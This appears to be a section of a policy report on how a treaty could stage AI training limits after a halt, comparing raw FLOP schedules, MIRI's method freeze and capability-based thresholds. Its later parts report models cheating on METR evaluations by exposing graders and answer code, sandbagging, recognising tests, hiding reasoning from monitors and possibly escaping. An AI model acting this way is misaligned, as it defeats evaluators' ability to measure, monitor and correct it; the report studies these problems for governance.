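Parties could set the conversion factor without paired runs, by measuring it for each run, forecasting it for the whole field, or writing a yearly reduction of the limit into the treaty. With a forecast or a schedule, developers and inspectors would still count only raw FLOP, because the limit would already include the efficiency adjustment.

Measuring a factor for each run is the most direct way to account for accumulated efficiency gains, which differ between laboratories. A laboratory that has made training ten times as efficient gets a tenth of the raw allowance of one that has made no gains. But measuring is slow and intrusive, because every new method needs its own paired comparisons, every estimate can be disputed, and the developer has to show its methods to people who may work for a rival state.

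Inspectors would not need to examine the laboratories' code if the parties estimated how much methods had improved across the whole field since the last gate and set one raw limit for everyone. Suppose they forecast a threefold improvement and want to double effective compute from 10^24 FLOP. The limit is then 6.7 × 10^23 raw FLOP. A developer whose methods improved sixfold could take a fourfold step, twice what the parties wanted. A developer whose methods improved only 1.5-fold would get no step, because its next model would have the same effective compute as the last approved one.

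The forecast is therefore least accurate for the laboratories that matter most, those furthest ahead. Forecasters could use published research and the results of test runs, but laboratories do not publish their best methods, and there may be few large runs during a halt. The parties could deliberately forecast high, but this would amount to adding the safety margin that supporters of raw FLOP propose.

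Some domestic regulators already have a version of this rule, because the law lets them adjust a compute threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. States could hardly renegotiate a treaty limit that often, so they would have to make a standing body responsible for the forecast of algorithmic progress or accept that it will usually be out of date.

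A schedule avoids these decisions. For example, the treaty could lower the raw limit each year to a third of the previous year's level unless the parties agree to raise it. Nobody would have to measure anything, there would be nobody to lobby, and every developer would know the limit years ahead. A schedule also works during the halt itself, when a fixed limit would become looser each year as algorithms improve.

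A wrong guess about how fast methods improve compounds each year. Over four years, a threefold yearly reduction lowers the limit by a factor of 81. If methods improved twofold a year, they became 16 times as efficient, and the limit is about five times tighter than the parties intended. If they improved sixfold a year, they became 1,296 times as efficient, and the limit is 16 times looser than intended.

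A falling limit also affects more people. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the same schedule reaches about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which is below the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP in the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The treaty would then ban runs that universities and small companies can afford. Heim and Koessler describe the same dilemma for domestic rules. Better algorithms make runs with less compute dangerous, which is a reason to lower a threshold, but they are also a reason to raise it, because otherwise regulators have to supervise a growing number of small developers.

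Heim and Koessler also mention thresholds that move automatically with the largest current model, for instance by staying a factor of ten below it. That might suit a regulator following a moving frontier. In a halt, though, the threshold would stay fixed while training methods kept improving, because the largest model would stop growing. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold as they learn more, and a treaty schedule would need the same provision, at least for tightening the limit.

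The rules can be combined. A schedule could lower the general limit during the halt, since developers would only have to report a FLOP count. At each escalation step, the parties could then allow a few developers to train above that limit if they submit to paired runs. Only those developers would have to open their methods to inspectors, and the measured factors would show whether the schedule had kept up with progress at the best laboratories.

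## The case for freezing training methods and then counting FLOP

If raw FLOP is a poor measure because the conversion factor A keeps rising, states could try to hold A constant. They would ban work on better training methods, allow only the methods that existed when the halt began, and measure every later step in raw FLOP. The fullest version of this idea is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. *The Closing Window* bases its plan for restraining AI on that draft and likewise combines a compute threshold with limits on research that would undermine the threshold.

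### What the draft would restrict

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, approval or check on methods |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, listed methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

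In the monitored band, the developer gives an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, an estimate of the FLOP and access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's whitelist. During the run, the agency may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

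The drafters define training methods broadly, to include the architecture, the rules for adjusting parameters, the ways of selecting or generating data, the division of work among chips, and the algorithms for reinforcement learning. The definition excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as a better way of writing prompts. MIRI expects the list to contain methods from before the agreement, so inspectors who found a newer one in a developer's code would have evidence of illegal research.

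The research limits cover general-purpose training methods that would greatly raise capability or cut the compute it requires, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A faster chip leaves A unchanged, but it makes a secret data centre easier to hide. The agency would sort restricted research into work that states must monitor and work they must prohibit. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Applied work in fields such as medicine, materials science and robotics would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

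### Why a FLOP limit would fail without research limits

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but they propose it because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, and limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that neither chip controls nor a research ban would be enough alone.

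The drafters worry partly about slow, steady progress. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so inspectors would have to lower the monitoring threshold by two-thirds each year to keep the same assurance about what people can train. The draft requires states to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and at that rate the threshold would fall below a single chip within three years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

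A schedule of yearly cuts to the raw limit has the same problem, because after some years the limit falls too low for inspectors to enforce. Stopping improvement in training methods would avoid this.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, that is nearly two years of progress at once. A treaty that cut its limit threefold every year would be 2.4 times too loose as soon as developers adopted such a method, and there might be little warning, whereas steady progress can be seen in advance. Whether sudden or steady progress is the greater threat depends on the average rate, though. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that catch-up progress, the fall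 in the compute needed to match an existing model, might be as fast as 60x a year. At that pace the transformer would amount to about six months of progress, and steady progress would be the greater threat to a fixed limit.

Neither rate would matter if a different approach to AI succeeded. The drafters think alternatives to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, would probably need far less compute, so a FLOP limit would not restrain them. The draft therefore lets the agency extend the research limits to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

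A freeze would also make the results of a step easier to predict. Scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and MIRI says this is why they cannot forecast the field precisely today. MIRI thinks that if a halt had effectively stopped progress on both, "maybe we could make some solid predictions" from scaling laws. Evaluators could then train a series of models below the limit and estimate how the next size up would perform, without correcting for new methods.

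### A step when methods stay the same

If the parties take the best method on the whitelist as their reference method, A is 1 for any run that uses it. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP is then a fourfold step in effective compute as well.

The first steps out of a halt like MIRI's would also return to amounts of compute that developers have probably used before. Three fourfold steps would bring the limit to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, probably less than the largest existing models used. The fourth, to 2.6 × 10^26, would be the first likely to exceed what they used. Evaluators would have had years to study models trained at these scales. The new models wouldn't be exactly comparable to the old ones, because the newest methods on the whitelist may be better than those used for the largest old models. Even so, the parties would learn how well their gate works before the models became unprecedented.

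A could still rise under a freeze, because developers may combine the techniques on the whitelist. Before the halt, each laboratory kept some methods to itself. If two laboratories each had a secret technique that doubles efficiency and the list includes both, the first developer to combine them could get a fourfold gain without using anything new. A fourfold FLOP step would then be a sixteenfold effective step. The parties could prevent this by approving complete training recipes, or by requiring a run at the old limit with the best known combination before raising that limit.

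Data could improve too. MIRI claims only that its agreement would limit improvements in data quality "to some extent." Inspectors would see the data and check the methods used to select it, but people would keep writing, and strong models trained before the halt would keep producing text that developers could train on.

Better prompting would stay legal, and the drafters expect it could make an old model perform much better on some critical test. They want the agency to track such discoveries. At a gate, evaluators would need to test each model with the best prompting known at the time, or they would underestimate what the permitted models can do.

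The parties would also have to decide whether to raise the limit on post-training along with the main one. There is a good reason to leave it unchanged at first. If both limits rose fourfold, developers could give an existing frontier model 4 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training. That could produce a model more capable than any existing one, while newly trained models were still catching up with the old ones.

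### Admitting a new method is a step too

The whitelist probably could not stay closed throughout a staged exit. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Some of those solutions would surely be new training methods, which developers could use in monitored runs only if the agency added them to the list, and a method that makes a model more reliable may well make it more capable too.

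Under the draft, the agency can change the list without changing the FLOP limit. Suppose it admits a method that improves on the old ones as much as the transformer did. The limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, but the first full-size run with the new method has an effective compute of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a larger step than raising the limit fourfold. If the parties admitted the method and raised the limit fourfold at the same gate, the step would be about 29x.

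Admitting new methods and raising the FLOP limit therefore have to count toward the same step. For a fourfold step, the parties can raise the limit fourfold and keep the old methods, admit a method that doubles efficiency and double the limit, or admit the 7.2x method and lower the limit to about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They would be wise to make only one kind of change at each gate, so that evaluators know why if the next models turn out stronger than expected.

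The draft has no rule for measuring how large a step it is to admit a training method, and it is unclear whether anyone else has proposed one. Finke envisions gradual increases only in the compute limit.

The agency could compare the listed methods with and without the candidate, in the same kind of paired runs that measure effective compute. The draft already lets it test models trained within the limits and study what capabilities each level of FLOP can produce, which would supply the reference curve. But comparing general-purpose training methods is close to the research that the treaty restricts, so the agency would need an exemption. It would also have to test the candidate together with everything else on the list, because the combined gain from two techniques may not equal the product of their separate gains. Whoever proposed the method would want its measured gain to be small, because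 a larger gain would lower the limit.

Under a freeze, states would still need to estimate the conversion factor, but much less often. With a whitelist, the agency measures each new method once for everyone, and it can refuse the method until the measurements are convincing. A developer that uses an unlisted technique has broken the rules whether the gain is 5% or fivefold, so inspectors only have to recognise the technique. This advantage over counting effective compute holds even if the agency's estimates are rough.

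The freeze also has to last as long as the FLOP limit. If developers are confident that a fixed-term agreement will end, Finke expects them to spend the remaining time preparing for faster development. A research ban would make much of that preparation illegal, but the five-year agreement Finke recommends may lapse at the end of its term. The limit and the ban would then end on the same day, and developers could change both C and A at once. It would be safer to keep the whitelist in force until the parties had raised the FLOP limit as far as they meant to.

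### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities, but say the limits target only research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification. They hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they accept that the ban might have to be fairly broad within it. The ban would affect applied researchers too. A hospital could train a diagnostic model with listed methods, but its staff could not publish a much better general training method if they found one on the way.

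The drafters point out that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This precedent is weak support for banning a field's main line of work, especially with penalties that Scher says could include prison.

Nuclear secrecy is a closer precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about nuclear weapons as soon as anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The drafters note that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. MIRI has published a separate paper on the litigation risks of AI regulation in the United States, including free-speech challenges under the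 First Amendment. A state that could not enforce the research ban at home could not promise its rivals that A would stay fixed.

### The vague boundary

The draft restricts work that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute they need, and reasonable people will disagree about both words. Researchers often learn how much an idea helps only by trying it. The drafters would have a division of the agency interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions. They compare this division to the US office that decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Scher's later work on verification leaves open which research to restrict.

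This matters less for the size of an escalation step than it does for scientists, because inspectors would compare a run with the whitelist and would not have to decide whether the research behind it was significant. But the whitelist must still define what counts as a technique, since efficiency gains can come from something as minor as a new training schedule. If every such setting counts, developers will need permission constantly, and if none does, they will be able to make these gains without it. The draft has the agency approve a set of small changes before each run. This is sensible for changes during training, but the draft doesn't specify how much settings may differ between runs.

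### The scope for abuse

A government that tracks chips, inspects training runs and monitors researchers could use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the current path is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states would reduce the danger of misuse.

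The reply persuades only readers who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. It also defends the agreement as a whole, while the choice here is whether to add research controls to a FLOP limit. Governments would have to monitor chips in either case, but research controls would also require them to monitor scientists. Whether that extra power is justified depends on how quickly training methods would improve without the controls, and on whether the controls would stop that improvement.

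One reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to train a superintelligence. The reader argued that a ban at that scale would be very impractical to enforce, and that the world should make plans that don't require one. MIRI concedes part of this. Under its draft, nobody checks methods below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is betting that illegal research will not find a way to build superintelligence with so little compute.

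## The case for defining steps by what models can do

Any compute limit rests on a guess about how capable a model can become with a given amount of training. States could avoid that guess by limiting capability directly. They would agree on what the next models may be able to do, let developers get there by any method, and end the step when a model reached that level. Better algorithms, cleaner data and more chips would all count toward the same limit, because states would measure only the result. Nobody would have to calculate a conversion factor or keep a list of approved techniques.

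Finke thinks a limit based on what models can do might never need relaxing, because it would block only dangerous models. Examples are AI that can replicate itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But Finke thinks nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to get around them. States may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

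### Points on an index or a list of abilities

The parties could set the limit as a score on a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), about a fifth of all possible pairings, and fitted the formula

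score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the formula gives each model a single C for all benchmarks, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

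The formula also corrects for a fault of raw scores, which is that equal gains in capability add fewer points as a score nears 100%. On an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, models with capabilities of 2, 2.55, 3.1 and 3.65 score about 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%, so three equal gains add 25 points, then 15, then 6.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Parties that wanted a step worth about three months of progress at the old pace could allow a rise of 0.14 units. Ho and colleagues found the same gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.

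Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. If he is right, a rise of 0.14 units at the top of the scale could matter far more than the same rise lower down. An escalation step is a distance on the scale, so the objection applies to it more strongly than to a ranking.

An index also averages over skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A developer could stay under a limit on the average while its model became exceptionally good at the skill that caused the most concern.

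A list of named capabilities avoids the averaging, because the step ends when a model can do any one of the things on the list. OpenAI's safety policy has thresholds like this, and its highest level for hacking, called Critical, shows how one might be worded. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

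Rival states could argue at length over what "many" and "hardened" mean. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps to avoid such disputes, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

A capability index and a list of capability thresholds can lead to different treatment of the same models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with two new models in November 2026. Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, but OpenAI judged that only Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A treaty based on the index would have treated the two almost alike, while a list that included this threshold would have stopped Astra.

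### A threshold for automated AI research

If the list had only one entry, it should probably be the ability to automate AI research, because a model that can do this may speed up the development of every later model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy organisation, centred a report on this ability in August 2026. The month before, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thought "pace" was too vague and proposed a definition, which Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Under this definition, governments would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They would encourage any company that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing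 AI.

IFP argues that concrete thresholds would make compromise easier. People who disagree about pacing often disagree about how far automation can go, so a sceptic can accept a threshold they believe nobody will reach. The same could be true of states negotiating a way out of a halt.

IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set the thresholds in guidelines that would also include "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a given capability triggers a safeguard or a decision about release. Its proposed response to a breach is milder than a halt, and it says AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. Davidson (2025) had already proposed something stricter for companies in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he calls a rough research note. He describes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress and a set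 of early warning signs. A company that saw the signs would pause development unless it already had protective measures in place.

Drafters would then have to decide which tests show that a model can automate research. OpenAI's tests include finding the cause of a failed experiment, cutting the time needed to train a small language model, and improving an existing model within a fixed budget. These tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Research also involves choosing what to work on, and models are much weaker at that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested both in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations,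 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The gap may be even wider in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He concludes that the trends greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can finish, and that the discrepancy is growing. He argues that this is partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that can be graded automatically.

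A limit based on tasks with checkable answers would therefore stop a run much earlier than one based on tasks that require research judgment. For a treaty, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, but it would still be a serious mistake, and developers would have good evidence to support their complaints.

Parties could instead measure how much AI is speeding up progress, but that is no easier to settle. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking showed capabilities growing faster with its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities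 are improving rapidly*.

### The model already exists when the tests begin

The main objection, which led MIRI to choose a compute limit, is that nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. The MIRI draft does define superintelligence by ability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model outside its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

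A late discovery matters because a trained model is hard to contain. In an explainer for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) points out that thieves could copy the model or, if it were capable enough, it might try to escape. *The Closing Window* argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor the everyday use of AI chips as well as training, either to detect forbidden work, such as the design of biological weapons, or to check that chips ran only approved models. Avoiding the training would take far less effort.

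Supporters of capability limits can reply that the parties don't have to wait for the finished model. Before a training run, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, and inspectors refuse permission if the forecast is above the limit. During the run, inspectors test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and training stops if one reaches the limit.

Each part of this reply has a weakness. Forecasts from past trends are imprecise even when data are plentiful. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their index and projected that models of October 2028 would handle tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That forecast also assumes continued progress in the field, so it would not apply after a halt. Forecasts for a particular training run can use the relation between compute and test scores, but that relation changes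 when methods improve, and a capability limit is supposed to cope with such improvements.

Until a checkpoint has been post-trained, it may do badly at long tasks that it could do easily afterward. Inspectors would therefore have to post-train a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, ideally with as much skill as the developer. Testing also takes time, as Anthropic found when it had to lengthen the interval between its tests. Either the chips sit idle while inspectors work, or training continues and the model may pass the limit before anyone has the results.

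Stopping a training run also leaves a final checkpoint of a model at or near the limit, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could resume training. The parties would have to delete the checkpoint or secure it. If they let people use the model, they would also need to allow for the capabilities that better prompts and tools might add.

A buffer would help allow for test error and for gains between tests. Suppose the limit is 3.0 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, the tests may be wrong by 0.1, and a model may gain 0.15 between tests. Training should then stop at a measured 2.75. Task length grows exponentially with units on the scale, so even this small buffer covers a large difference in task length. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, a model at 3.0 can handle tasks about two and a half times as long as a model at 2.75.

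### How the scales performed in 2026

The buffer also depends on knowing the measurement error, and in 2026 some errors were much larger than 0.1 units. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. It once hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work, and another time it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

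| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the choice of scoring convention makes a difference of over 16 months of progress. Neither convention clearly suits a treaty, because a model that breaks into the marking system hasn't done the task but has shown a skill that should worry a safety inspector.

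METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Evaluators at the first gate after a halt would have no recent trend to use.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra achieved this with a "Provider Adapter" harness, specialised software that rival developers could not use. With the benchmark's neutral Standard harness, it scored 62.7%. Under a treaty limit of 80%, the same model would have been legal or illegal depending on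 the harness.

Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing models once the best models score near the maximum. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated later that year that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method exaggerated the difficulty of new benchmarks. About 14 months after Tier 4's launch, Astra scored 98% on it by OpenAI's account, or 97.6% according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so Tier 4 can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model. Benchmarks would probably stay useful for longer in a halt, when nobody trains stronger models, but scores would start to approach the maximum again as the limit rose.

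An index can still be used after one benchmark is lost because its operators can add harder ones. But they have to refit the formula each time, and the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, using an easy benchmark called WinoGrande. New data can still change the estimates for old models, so a treaty that specified only "3.0 units" might mean something different a year later.

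One remedy is to define the step by the gap between two models that anyone can retest. Ho and colleagues suggest this as a way to explain their scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a rise of about 0.5 units is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump". Drafters could allow a quarter of that jump and recalculate both models' scores whenever the index changed. This would stabilise the unit, but it would not resolve Lewis's doubt about whether equal distances mean equal improvements.

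### Hidden ability

Capability scores are hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to lower them. A capability limit would give developers a reason to want low scores. OpenAI had a strong incentive to show what Astra could do with its best harness. If a high score would have ended the training run, the company would have had an incentive to give inspectors the weaker one.

Evaluators can also miss abilities that nobody is hiding, often because they lack time, good prompts or the right tools. This is called under-elicitation. Finke describes a comparable problem in tests of safeguards. In one study, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and no single tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Inspectors testing a model before the next step could likewise miss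 abilities that the public would later find.

Models may also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). Rodriguez says researchers have caught models doing this after the models inferred that a high score would prevent their release. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a recent case, but the evidence is ambiguous. According to thezvi, its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. Two outside evaluators got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. Thezvi's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. Refusals could also explain part of the pattern, because developers train models to decline dangerous biology questions and evaluators score refusals differently.

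To underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise them, and recent models often do. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI accepts that test recognition limits what its alignment results can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some experiments it was better at evading people who monitored its reasoning.

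This evidence bears more directly on how models behave than on what they can do. A model that knows it is taking a mathematics test may simply try harder. But behaviour also matters at a gate, because inspectors want to know whether a model would use a dangerous ability without permission, and good behaviour during a test it recognises is weak evidence that it wouldn't. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

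Inspectors could guard against hidden skills by training a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test, which should make a skill harder to conceal, or by building tests from records of real use. Both methods would require much more access than a benchmark score does, and neither would prove that the model lacked an ability. A high score shows that a model can do something, but a low score may mean only that the test failed to reveal an ability, so a limit that requires low scores before training can continue relies on the weaker evidence.

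### Stopping at whichever limit comes first

The parties could use both limits, stopping a run when it reached an agreed amount of compute or when a checkpoint reached an agreed capability, whichever came first. Scher and colleagues' draft comes close, because its agency can pause a run below the FLOP limit if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The agency can also pause a whole class of runs, so a surprise at one laboratory could stop runs at others that use the same method. But the draft does not define "worrisome", and a combined rule would name the capabilities in advance.

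Suppose the last approved model used the reference method and 10^24 FLOP, and the parties want at most a fourfold step. They set the compute limit at 4 × 10^24 raw FLOP. They set the capability limit at the index score they would expect from the reference method at that size, and add a short list of named abilities. A laboratory with a method ten times as efficient should reach that score at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute limit, and has to stop there even if nobody knew about the efficiency gain beforehand.

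For this to work, the tests have to begin early, because the laboratory's model would match the last approved one at only 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors tested at 10^22 FLOP, at every doubling after that and at the compute limit, a full run would need about ten rounds of tests. Even then, a model could pass the capability limit just after one test and train on nearly twice as much compute before the next test caught it.

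If the tests miss the model's ability, the run continues to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its effective compute is 40 times that of the last approved model. The compute limit ends the run there, but the step is ten times as large as the parties intended. The parties should therefore set the compute limit with the same margin for better methods that they would need if they had no capability tests. They should never raise the limit during a run because of a low test score.

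Steps defined by capability also need a rule for inconclusive tests. METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodriguez says the testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Under a combined rule, an inconclusive result should count as reaching the limit, which would give developers a reason to make their models easy to test.

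## How fast efficiency has improved and how large a jump a step could hide

Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers disagree about which models to compare and how to judge whether a newer model matches an older one, and this disagreement matters greatly for a step out of a halt.

### About threefold a year in pre-training

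The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a rate of 2.83x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total gain over the period at 22,000x. Performance meant how well a model predicts text. According to *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes behind one AI forecast, the models were scored on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two older collections of English text.

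Anson Ho, the study's lead author, reviewed the field for Epoch AI in February 2026, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He gives the threefold estimate a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, calculated on updated data and wider than the one first published. His team fitted a formula that linked performance to model size, data and release date, and assumed that efficiency depended only on the date. That treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given moment, which Ho calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher on AI progress, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If he meant the exponential rate, threefold a year would become about 13% a year.

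Other work on older data gives similar central figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5x a year. The interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to gains of 8x to 1.4x a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found 3x a year for language models, with an interval of 2x to 40x. As a check, Ho adds a single comparison: gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies 2x to 5x a year.

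*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, is much more sceptical. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size and data, improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the threefold figure to older inventions that bring larger gains as training runs grow. Its author says they have no experience training language models.

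The essay also tests this view on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. The author's rough guess is that cheaper hardware explains 6x of this fall, better learning methods 5x, software that uses the chips more fully 2.5x, and better data 8x. Only the methods and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

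The distinction between FLOP and cost also affects how far a treaty could rely on companies' own numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. According to the essay, he may have counted some of the gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and finds that they run at 40% of their top speed, down from 60%, until its engineers bring them back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5x improvement in method, but a FLOP count already includes it, because the chips are performing 1.5 times as many operations.

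### Compute saved and capability gained

The 2024 study stops before reasoning models and measures only text prediction. Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with their capability scale, using the formula

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability that a model gains from more training compute, and b is the quality of the method and data. If b rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute.

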